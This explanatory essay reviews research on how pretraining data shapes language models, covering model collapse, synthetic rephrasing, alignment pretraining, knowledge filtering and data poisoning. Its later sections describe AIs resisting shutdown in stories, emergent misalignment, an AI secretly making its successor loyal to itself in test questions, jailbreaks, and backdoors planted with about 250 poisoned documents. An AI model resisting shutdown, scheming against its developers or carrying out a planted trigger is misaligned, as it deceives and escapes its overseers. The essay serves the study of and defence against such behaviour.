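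Ruis and colleagues used this method to compare facts with reasoning. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on two of the company Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as the slope of the line through two points. Then the researchers looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents for each question:

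| Model | Factual answers found | Mathematical answers found |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

The figure for facts is probably lower in the larger model because the questions it was asked were more obscure. For the mathematical questions, many of the influential documents showed how to solve that kind of problem. A document explaining how to calculate a slope, in a formula or in code, was among the 100 most influential documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. Documents that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers were different. This was not true of most of the factual questions.

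This suggests that the models had learned a procedure from many examples and applied it to new numbers. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers did find answers to individual steps in the sample, in documents that ranked too low to make the top 500. Code was heavily over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful documents for mathematics, which is compatible with Zhao, Fang and colleagues' doubts about the benefits of code.

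The method has several limits. The 5 million documents contain 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the pretraining text, so the sample could have missed a rare document with the exact answer. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, but can't rule it out. They also ignored the effect of fine-tuning, although the fine-tuned models wrote the answers, and calculated influence only through the layers that process each position separately, not through attention. Influence scores estimate changes in probability, which don't always change whether an answer is right. In a separate test, though, removing the highest-ranked documents from a fine-tuning set and retraining lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

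### Improbable questions and answers

A model that has learned a procedure may still apply it unreliably. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted that next-token training would make models more accurate when the task, the question or the right answer is common in text, even if this should make no difference. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks with a single correct answer. These were GPT-4's results:

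| Task | Common case | Accuracy | Rare case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a simple cipher | Answer is a likely sentence | 51% | Answer is an unlikely string of words | 13% |
| Reverse the order of words | Answer is a likely sentence | 97% | Answer is an unlikely string of words | 53% |
| Encode a sentence in a cipher | Sentence is likely | 21% | Sentence is unlikely | 11% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Usual rules | 42% | Rare version of the rules | 23% |

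In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence in which each letter had been shifted 13 places along the alphabet. When the letters of the same sentence were shifted 12 places, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet," though the sentence was about something not planned from the beginning. A 13-place shift is a popular way to hide spoilers and jokes online, and it appears more than 100 times as often in web text as a 12-place shift.

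A prediction that combines evidence from the prompt with how common different texts are can be wrong when the correct answer is unusual. Suppose a model is decoding a message, and the coded letters favour the correct but unusual sentence by 20 to 1 over a wrong sentence that is 100 times as common. Combining the two ratios puts the wrong sentence ahead by 5 to 1. Favouring common text is useful when the prompt contains a typing error, since the common reading is usually what the writer meant.

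These models are now more than three years old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how well efficient programs can approximate the answers to optimisation problems. OpenAI released the proof along with a version for the proof checker Lean. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof contains a completely new construction. No corpus contained this proof, so the model can't have memorised it, though it may have built the proof partly from familiar techniques.

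The best models can still get much easier questions wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people, built from ones that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a question counted as correct only if the model was right across repeated tries and close variants.

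Some of that drop would occur even if wording made no difference. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each try would get five in a row right only 86% of the time. Mistakes in visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so most weren't the kind that McCoy and colleagues studied. Still, the results show that a high score on one version of a question doesn't establish that a model can answer it reliably.

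### How much does pretraining explain?

The models McCoy and colleagues tested were trained mostly to predict the next token. Recent models also go through long reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many problems and a program raises the probability of the answers that earn a reward. This works only if some of the answers are right. If a base model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, it has a 6% chance of solving it at least once in 64 tries. If it solves the problem once in a million tries, the chance is 0.006%. Pretraining therefore strongly affects which problems a model can start to learn from.

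Controlled comparisons support this. Wu and colleagues changed the pretraining loss, and *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* added extra midtraining. Both changes still made a difference after post-training. Ruis and colleagues also cite three 2024 studies in which fine-tuning on worked examples mainly strengthened abilities a model already had.

But pretraining doesn't fully determine the outcome. The correlation that Fan and colleagues found between accuracy before and after fine-tuning leaves roughly two-thirds of the variance unexplained. During reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to solve easier problems may also begin to solve harder ones it never solved before, so a base model's success rate on a hard problem can be a poor guide to what it could do after long training. None of these comparisons used problems nearly as hard as the Unique Games Conjecture, so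 they can't show how much of that proof depended on abilities from pretraining and how much on later training.

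## What happens when the training text was written by a model?

Machine-written text gets into training data in two ways. A developer may collect web pages without knowing which ones came from a language model, so each generation of models trains partly on the unfiltered output of earlier ones. Or a developer may deliberately have a model rewrite human text, for instance as questions and answers, and train on the result alongside the original. Experiments on the two have given very different results, though people often cite warnings about the first as objections to the second.

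*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) has the best measurement of how many web pages contain machine-written text. In a sample of more than 5 million pages from 2019 to 2026, the share rose from almost zero before 2022 to nearly 25% in August 2026. A page counts even if a model wrote only part of it, so 25% isn't the share of all web text that models wrote. Programs that detect machine-written text sometimes flag human writing and sometimes miss text from a model, so the researchers combined several programs and corrected for their error rates. The share was higher in English than in other languages, much lower on .gov and .edu sites than on .com sites, and highest among the pages least connected to the rest of the web.

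The figure is higher for new articles alone. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, cite their company's estimate that models now write as many online articles as people do.

### How rare text disappears

Druck and Smith use a die to explain why training on a model's output can go wrong. Suppose you roll a fair die ten times and never get a 2. The chance of this is (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16%. If you then make a new die whose probabilities match those ten rolls, 2 has a probability of zero. It can never come back, because each later die is based only on rolls of the one before. If you keep rolling and replacing the die, other numbers disappear too, until only one is left.

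Rare text is the most likely to disappear. A phrase that occurs on average once in a million sentences has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of a million. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues call this process model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). A model loses rare content in the early stage, and by the late stage its output has little resemblance to the original text and usually much less variety. Sampling is the main cause, but a model that is too small or badly trained adds further errors.

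They tested this by fine-tuning OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. The fine-tuned model read the articles in blocks of 64 tokens and wrote the next 64 tokens after each block, producing a collection of the same size. They fine-tuned the next model on that collection, and so on. When they kept none of the original articles, perplexity on real articles rose from 20 to 28. That was still far better than the 115 that OPT-125M scored without fine-tuning, but some of the output was absurd. The ninth generation continued a passage about English church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

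When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original articles in each generation's training data, the models got only slightly worse. The researchers also generated text with beam search, which keeps only the few most probable continuations at each step. This under-represented improbable text from the first generation and may have exaggerated the decline.

### Adding text instead of replacing it

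New pages on the web add to the old ones rather than replacing them. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared both cases by training models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on the TinyStories collection. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size to train the next one. The loss on the original stories rose with each generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones.

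The models in the second group also had more training text, so as a control, the researchers trained other models on equally large collections written entirely by the previous model. These models still got worse, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so even the "real" text in this experiment came from models.

The researchers also proved a limit for a simple linear model. If the first generation has an error of 1, the errors add up roughly as follows:

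| Training text for generation *i* | Total error | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Only the last model's output, same amount each time | 1 + 1 + 1 + … | 100 |
| Only the last model's output, *i* times as much | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … | 5.2 |
| All earlier text plus the last model's output | At most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … | 1.6 |

In the last row, the newest batch is only one part in *i* of the training text, so its random errors move the model by 1/*i* as much and add 1/*i*² as much squared error. Summed over all generations, these 1/*i*² terms never exceed 1.65. But an error 1.6 times as large still makes the model worse, and *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that a model trained on accumulated text can end up worse than one trained on human text alone. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' image models kept getting slowly worse even when data accumulated, and the faces they generated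 lost details such as glasses.

New human text helps more than keeping the old. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, analysed a model that estimates next-token probabilities by counting. Each generation trains on *n* tokens, of which a share α is new human text and the rest comes from the previous model. The error eventually settles at

final error ÷ first error = 1 ÷ [1 − (1 − 1/*n*) × (1 − α)²]

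When *n* is large, the ratio is 1.3 if 50% of the text is new human text, 5.3 if 10% is, and about 50 if 1% is. With no human text, the ratio is *n*, as in the case of the die with one number left. If the amount of training text keeps growing and the share of new human text, α, never falls below some fixed level, the error shrinks to zero. This is a model of word counts, so the exact ratios don't apply to a transformer.

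Filtering the text with a detector can raise α, the share that is human-written. Suppose 75% of the text is human-written, and the detector removes 80% of the machine-written text along with 5% of the human-written text. About 93% of what remains is then human-written.

### Did the model collapse?

Researchers disagree about whether these results count as collapse, partly because they define the word differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some require the average error to grow without limit, others count any increase in it, and others concern lost variety or invented content.

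In a 2023 experiment, the error of a model that produced images of faces doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues pointed to the levelling off in the same chart as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

An average error can also hide the loss of rare text, because rare text contributes very little to the average. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the catastrophic predictions mostly depend on the unrealistic assumption that developers discard all earlier text, but they take the loss of rare text seriously. The experiments with accumulated text support both points.

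Work from 2026 hasn't settled the debate over model collapse. Xie and Hu (2026) say in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that even a small share of machine-written text can cause collapse and that recovery is nearly impossible. Bakshi and Chakraborty say a series of models has collapsed if the last model's error is larger than the first's. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, use a higher standard, comparing each model with one trained on the same amount of natural data.

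Wu, Zhou and Su also study networks of models that train on one another's output, which is closer to the real web. In their theory, a model collapses if it learns from models that keep retraining on generated text with no path back to a stable source. A stable source can be human text or a model that no longer changes. This helps explain why a small model can learn successfully from the output of a fixed larger one.

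### Rewriting human text

When developers have a model rewrite human documents, they go back to the originals each time, so errors don't build up across generations as they do with the die. This practice is now very common. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026), the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens for the Trinity models. About 6.5 trillion came from rephrasing web pages, 1 trillion were multilingual, and 800 billion were code. The largest Trinity model, with 400 billion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens from a mixture of 20 trillion.

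Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, to find out when such text helps. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model rephrased web pages, either in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers. It also wrote "textbooks" from scratch, with only keywords or outlines from the web as a starting point. Kang and colleagues then measured the loss on many kinds of held-out human text:

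| Training text | Compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Rephrased pages only | No better |
| One-third rephrased pages, two-thirds web text | Same loss 5 to 10 times sooner in large runs |
| Textbooks only | Clearly worse |
| One-third textbooks, two-thirds web text | Better after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two-thirds textbooks, one-third web text | Worse |

In a finer search, the best share of Wikipedia-style text was about 30%, while the best share of textbooks was often below 5% in small runs. Kang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 1% of synthetic data was enough to harm a small GPT-2. They saw no such effect with rephrased pages, but their results for textbooks did look like the predicted collapse. Each of their models trained on generated text for only one round, so the study can't show what many rounds would do.

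The web text in this comparison was unfiltered, which probably makes rephrasing look better than it would against a good corpus. A model asked to rephrase text in clear, well-organised English also removes clutter, and a filter could remove some of it with much less computation.

### Which prompt, and which generator?

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, used a stronger baseline. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half of them rephrased and half taken from the FineWeb pages with the highest educational scores. Only the instructions to the rephrasing model changed:

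| Training text | Average score on 12 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Pages rewritten as mathematics problems with solutions | 15.3 |
| As tables, each with a question and answer | 14.8 |
| As varied questions and answers | 14.6 |
| As lists of frequently asked questions | 14.5 |
| As tutorials | 14.3 |
| As Wikipedia-style articles | 13.1 |
| As summaries | 13.0 |
| DCLM, with no rewriting | 13.8 |
| The best FineWeb pages, with no rewriting | 11.8 |

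Scores varied by up to about half a point between repeated runs, so the order of the middle rows is uncertain. Still, changing the format of a page helped more than paraphrasing it. As with the DCLM team's best filter, some of the gain may come from training on text that looks like the benchmark questions.

Increasing the size of the rewriting model beyond 1 billion parameters made little difference. With the mathematics prompt, a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters gave a score of 15.3 and one with 27 billion gave 14.8, while one with 270 million was clearly too small. Kang and colleagues also found that larger models stopped helping, but at a larger size. Text from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was better than text from a 3-billion-parameter one, but the 70-billion-parameter version brought no further improvement.

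Variety in model-written training text may matter more than how exactly the text follows instructions. A small Qwen 3 model followed the mathematics prompt perfectly in a sample of 1,000 outputs, while SmolLM2, a model of the same size, wrote a complete solution only 68% of the time. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's text did better. In a larger sample, 7,619 of Qwen's 10,000 outputs began with the same word, "Problem", whereas SmolLM2's had 1,897 different openings. Niklaus and colleagues call the sameness of Qwen's outputs template collapse. SmolLM2's post-training had also included rewriting, so variety may not fully explain the result.

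Even poor pages were useful as source material for tutorials. Models trained on an equal mix of FineWeb's best pages and tutorials made from its lowest-scoring pages scored 13.0. This was better than the 11.8 from the best pages alone, but below the 14.3 from tutorials made from good pages.

The researchers used SmolLM2 to build FinePhrase, a public corpus of 486 billion rephrased tokens. This took about 14,700 hours of processor time on Nvidia H100 chips. An earlier corpus of 400 billion tokens, rewritten by a 70-billion-parameter model, took about 352,000 hours.

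In these tests, the best share of rephrased text was 60% to 80%, at least twice what Kang and colleagues recommend. Much of the difference is probably because Kang and colleagues measured loss on human text instead of benchmark scores. These two measures also conflicted in Nait Saada and colleagues' work on filters.

### Getting more from a small corpus

Rewriting could also help when a developer runs out of text and would otherwise have to repeat it. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, tested this with a method called SynPro. They gave models only a tenth of the text that the Chinchilla rule recommends, which was 800 million tokens for a model with 400 million parameters. The method works in a loop:

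1. Two small language models rewrite every document, one by rephrasing it and the other by changing its format.
2. The main model trains on the originals and the rewritten versions until it stops improving on a separate set of text.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the two rewriting models. It rewards text that is well written, faithful to the source and useful to the main model at its current stage.
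4. The adjusted models rewrite the same documents again, and the new versions join the old ones.

Yu and Xiong compared the methods by calculating how much distinct human text a model would need, in a single pass, to reach the same benchmark accuracy as each method. For the 400-million-parameter model, repetition was equivalent to 6.6 billion tokens, an earlier rephrasing method to 11.3 billion, and SynPro to 34.1 billion, 5.2 times as many as repetition. With other amounts of text and models of up to 2 billion parameters, SynPro's figure was 3.4 to 8.6 times that of repetition.

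These figures measure savings in text, not computation. SynPro's model trained on 48 billion tokens before it stopped improving, compared with 10.9 billion for the model trained on repeated text, and generating the synthetic text took additional computation. The size of the advantage also depends on how well the developer tunes training on repeated text. Kim et al. and Min got much better results from repeated text by changing the weight decay and the batch size.

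### What rewriting adds and what it loses

Rewording a fact helps a model retrieve it as well as recite it, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies. Changing the format also changes the emphasis. A question and answer can draw attention to a fact that the original mentions in passing, and a worked solution can spell out steps that the writer skipped. SynPro's full method, which uses both kinds of rewriting, closed 79% of the accuracy gap between training on repeated text and training on distinct text. It closed 41% without rephrasing and 29% without the format changes.

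A rewriting model can also add knowledge of its own, true or false. Before SynPro's reinforcement learning, only 34.8% of the reformatted texts in a sample were faithful to their source, and most of the others gave a wrong or unsupported answer. The training raised the faithful share to 96.1%. Without the reward for faithfulness, the method closed only 39% of the gap, so in this case inventing material did not help. Even with faithful rewrites, SynPro depends on outside data, because its rewriting models had already learned from a far larger corpus and it judges usefulness with a separate collection of instruction tasks.

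Rewritten text tends to be less varied than ordinary writing. Kang and colleagues found a slightly narrower range of words in generated text than in web text. In Niklaus and colleagues' tests, models trained partly on rephrased text did worse than the DCLM model on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday situation, and on PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects. Including original web text in the mixture recovered some of this ability. When the rephrased text took the form of tutorials, the average score was 14.3 with half original text and 12.3 with none.

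SynPro's results have the same pattern. The 2-billion-parameter model averaged 58.6%, compared with 57.8% for one trained on distinct human text, but it scored lower on HellaSwag, 53.9% compared with 56.5%. Yu and Xiong also found that their rewritten documents were closer to the originals in predictability than those from an untrained rewriting model, but still had fewer of the unusual passages that are hard for a language model to predict.

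## Does training text shape how a model behaves as well as what it knows?

The web contains a lot of writing about AI systems, from film plots in which computers turn on their owners to research papers on how a model might deceive its developers. A model trained on this text learns what AIs typically do in it. If a prompt describes an AI assistant facing a decision, the model predicts what such an assistant would do, and in a chatbot that prediction becomes the assistant's behaviour.

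Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 stories in which an AI discovers that its owners plan to switch it off, and the AI resists in 700 of them. The training loss is lowest when the model's predicted probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus, so a base model should give resistance a probability of about 0.7 in a similar story. A user's request is a different context from a story, and post-training also changes the probabilities, so the effect on a finished assistant could be much smaller.

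### The assistant as a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, give this explanation in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). To predict novels, speeches and forum posts, a base model has to learn how many kinds of people and fictional characters behave. In their view, the assistant is another such character, and post-training mostly determines what that character is like.

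In one experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to act as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so. In another test, someone started Claude Opus 4's response with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, and the model went on to say that the goal was making paperclips. Paperclip-making is a stock example in writing about AI takeovers, and Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that post-training encouraged this answer. The model probably took a plausible ending from its pretraining text, so the test is weak evidence that the assistant has any such goal.

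The theory also offers an explanation for emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. (Researchers call an AI's behaviour misaligned when it goes against what people intend.) Models trained to put security flaws in code when users hadn't asked for them have gone on to express a wish to harm people. Suppose the odds are 99 to 1 that the assistant is a helpful character rather than a malicious one, and that the malicious character is 50 times as likely as the helpful one to add an unrequested flaw. One example of such code reduces the odds to about 2 to 1, and a second makes the malicious character about 25 times as likely as the helpful one. If the user had asked for flawed code, both characters would write it and the odds would stay the same. Consistent with this, models trained in experiments on the same code, but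 with prompts that request the flaws, don't become broadly misaligned. Real training adjusts parameters gradually and doesn't calculate odds like these. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their theory explains.

### Changing what the corpus says about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea directly by training four models that differed mainly in their text about AI. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The first model used ordinary text. For the second, the researchers used a list of keywords to remove documents about AI, about 9% of the pretraining data, and replaced them with other documents from the corpus. For the third and fourth, they added synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and stories, that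 described AIs in difficult situations. These made up about 1% of the training text. The AIs chose the misaligned action in the third model's documents and the aligned one in the fourth's.

To test the models, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on essays, podcasts and textbook chapters about AI safety. Each describes a situation and gives two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, with roughly 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action:

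| Training text | Matched questions | Held-out questions | Matched questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI-related documents removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI, and it also improved answers to questions that had no matching documents. Adding misaligned examples had a small effect on questions with matching documents and none on the others. The filter was deliberately broad and also removed technical articles on machine learning, so we can't attribute the drop from 45% to 31% to removing frightening stories alone.

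All four models went through the same post-training on about two million conversations and 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The last column gives the results when the prompt also told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model with aligned examples still did best. Without that instruction, its rate was 13%, and the ordinary model's was 35%.

This is good evidence that text about AI can change a model's answers, but weaker evidence that it changes what a model would do. Choosing between two written options is much simpler than carrying out a long task with real opportunities to deceive someone. A single model wrote both the matched and held-out questions in the same format, so a trained model could do well on both by learning which option sounds more responsible. The researchers also trained each model only once.

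Models can also score low on this test without special documents. With the same instruction in the prompt, two released models of similar size, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, chose the misaligned action 8% and 13% of the time. Their training differed in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show what caused their low scores, but it leaves open whether aligned documents would add much to a more thorough training process.

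Tice and colleagues also tried adding fiction with kind and dependable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion, but it worked far less well than documents about specific high-stakes decisions. The aligned documents lowered average scores on seven general benchmarks by 2 to 4 percentage points. They also gave no consistent protection against emergent misalignment. All four models became broadly misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations.

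### Early or late?

Developers would prefer to add such documents late, because they could then improve an existing base model without repeating pretraining. In some of Tice and colleagues' runs, the aligned documents appeared only in the last billion tokens of base training. These models saw about a tenth as many, but after post-training they did as well as the model that saw them throughout, at 9%. Adding the documents only during midtraining gave 14%.

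*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026), a later study, found a much larger advantage for starting early. The researchers had a language model write first-person comments, which they inserted into about 10% of the training documents. Each comment judged the preceding text according to a written set of principles. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up only about half a percent of the training text. The researchers then gave all their models the same post-training and tested them on two-option moral dilemmas that the comments had not been written to address.

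In models with 3 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens, adding comments throughout pretraining lowered the share of risky choices by 18 percentage points compared with ordinary training. Adding the same comments only during midtraining did not lower it. In the dilemmas, the choices of models trained with comments throughout most favoured truthfulness and justice, while those of the other models most favoured learning and creativity.

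The results on timing may differ because the added text resembled the test more closely in one study than in the other. Tice and colleagues' documents described AIs making the kind of choice that the questions asked about, so a model could use them almost directly. Minder and colleagues' comments were about ordinary web pages, and the model had to apply the principles in those comments to new situations. Comments added during midtraining worked at least as well as comments added from the start at helping the model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

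The early comments improved the dilemma results by only about 2 points in models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, so small experiments might miss the benefit. The benefit at the larger size also depended on post-training with answers that followed the same style and principles. When Minder and colleagues later trained the finished models on chemistry questions, the models with early comments still made the best choices in the dilemmas, but all the models became much easier to jailbreak. Mixing in 5% of the earlier safety examples prevented this increase in jailbreaking.

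Another approach is to remove and rephrase harmful text during pretraining. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found no single best time to start doing this in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*. Models were often most robust in ordinary use when it started after 20% or 60% of the tokens. Starting at the beginning made them easier to steer towards safe answers when the generation method included a safety check.

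### Why some toxic text can help

A model trained without any examples of bad behaviour can have trouble recognising it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that models trained without toxic text, such as insults and slurs, produced less of it but were also worse at identifying it.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, looked at what happens after further steps to reduce toxicity. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens from C4, the filtered web corpus, and added posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive language, until these made up as much as 25% of the total. They then scored the toxicity of the models' output from 0 to 100:

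| Method of reducing toxicity | No 4chan posts | 10% 4chan posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Steering changes the numbers inside the model while it generates text. The researchers first find a direction in those numbers that separates toxic from harmless text, then shift the numbers away from the toxic end. Li and colleagues suggest that this works better when the model was trained on more toxic text, because the model then represents toxicity more separately from other concepts. A model trained on few toxic examples may use nearly the same direction for toxicity and an unrelated concept, so shifting one disturbs the other. In a tiny transformer trained on artificial sequences, the representation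 of a pattern became more separate from those of other patterns as its share of the training data grew.

Steering worked best when 4chan posts made up about 10% of the training data, and the steered models became more toxic again above that level. Stronger steering reduced the 10% model's toxicity to 2.6, but it also raised the loss on ordinary text from 2.62 to 3.23 nats, a large decline in quality. These models were small and trained on little text, so 10% is a poor guide for a large corpus, which may already contain plenty of toxic text.

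Tice and colleagues' results for misaligned examples partly follow the same pattern. The base model trained on these examples throughout was worse than the ordinary base model, but after post-training it was better. This fits the idea that a model can more easily learn to avoid behaviour it represents clearly, although Tice and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

Adding the misaligned examples late in training reversed the result. The base model chose the misaligned action 67% of the time when the researchers added them only during midtraining, and 74% when they added them only in the last billion tokens. After post-training, the rates were still 42% and 43%, compared with the ordinary model's 34%. So bad examples early in training may be harmless or even useful, while a smaller number near the end can, like junk social-media posts, do damage that post-training doesn't fully repair.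 It remains hard to explain why the model with misaligned examples throughout became markedly less misaligned early in midtraining, when their share of its training data hadn't changed.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers may also want a model to lack certain facts, such as those that would help someone make a biological weapon. They usually train the model to refuse requests for these facts, but the knowledge stays in its parameters. This protection is weak for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because users can remove the refusals with further training, often in a few hundred steps.

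In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered pretraining data to prevent models from learning certain facts about biology. They tested the models with questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. One filter removed every document containing at least two words from a list, which was about 8% of the pretraining documents. Another sent some of these documents to a small classifier and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% as much compute as training the model. The filtered models, which had 6.9 billion parameters, did no better than chance on the questions when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. On unrelated subjects, they did about as well as an unfiltered model.

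The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on scientific papers from the removed field. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best post-training defences withstood. One of those defences, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous text. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid it but had no such effect on the filtered models. A filtered model has no hidden knowledge to recover, so an attacker needs suitable text to teach it the subject. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' original training data, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone able to run a short attack could usually run a longer one.

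Filtering can't stop a model from using information that someone puts in the prompt, and a model that can search the web could find that information itself. When the prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer, the filtered models answered the biology questions well. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, so the two methods worked better together. But none of the defences withstood an attack that combined further training with information in the prompt.

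*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites the tenfold improvement in resistance. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences but recommends combining it with others. It adds that researchers don't yet know which training text leads to which abilities, so they can't always tell what to remove.

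O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering removes knowledge more effectively than tendencies, which could explain why this filter worked even though training on toxic text has benefits. A precise scientific fact comes from a small set of documents, and a model that never trains on them can't easily work it out. Rudeness requires no special knowledge, so a model can still produce it after most of the examples are removed. This explanation is a hypothesis, and Tice and colleagues' filter is a partial exception, because removing text about AI did reduce misaligned choices.

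### Training against a subject

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went a step further than filtering in *DETER*, published in November. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed the most medical 20% of an educational web corpus. During pretraining, after every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents. This step lowers the probability of the true next tokens instead of raising it. They then measured how much medical text each model needed in further training before it could predict medical papers as well as a model trained on the unfiltered corpus:

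| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering and reversed steps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

The advantage grew with model size, although the largest model used slightly different settings. Undoing a standard method of removing knowledge after pretraining took only about 1.5 times as much text as undoing filtering alone. The reversed steps had little effect on general text, but the models also became worse at biology, which overlaps with medicine.

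The protection was small in absolute terms, since even 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining text. Every method failed during the attacks Glarou and Jaggi ran. Filtering alone lasted only 0.10 million tokens, compared with 300 million in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, but the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical papers, which can improve just from learning their style and vocabulary, while O'Brien and colleagues tested specific knowledge. Nobody has yet tested the reversed steps on dangerous subjects or on models as large as those companies release.

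### A few hundred malicious documents

Anyone can publish a web page, so someone could try to plant a behaviour in future models by writing text for them to train on. Researchers call this data poisoning. The planted behaviour may appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger, which makes it hard to find in ordinary tests.

A small number of malicious documents can change a model's behaviour, and adding more clean text may not dilute their effect. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using a harmless test behaviour in which the model produces nonsense after a trigger. About 250 documents were enough at every size, while 100 were not. The largest models were no more resistant than the smallest, although they trained on more than 20 times as much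 clean text.

Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. If the attack required a fixed share of the training text, the larger model would have needed about 5,400 documents. A developer who worked out a safe percentage from small models would therefore allow far too many malicious documents in a large corpus. The percentage is also a misleading measure of how hard an attack is, because the same number of documents becomes a smaller share as corpora grow.

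Dilution probably fails partly because the trigger almost never occurs in clean text. Adding more ordinary English therefore gives the model few examples of what should follow the trigger and does little to correct the planted behaviour. A model can similarly learn from junk while keeping it separate from normal text, but here the separation helps the attacker. The result differs from Gu and colleagues' experiments with biographies, where a small model learned almost nothing from the biographies until they made up a large share of the text. Those biographies contained a great many separate facts competing for the model's limited capacity, while a planted behaviour can be a single simple rule.

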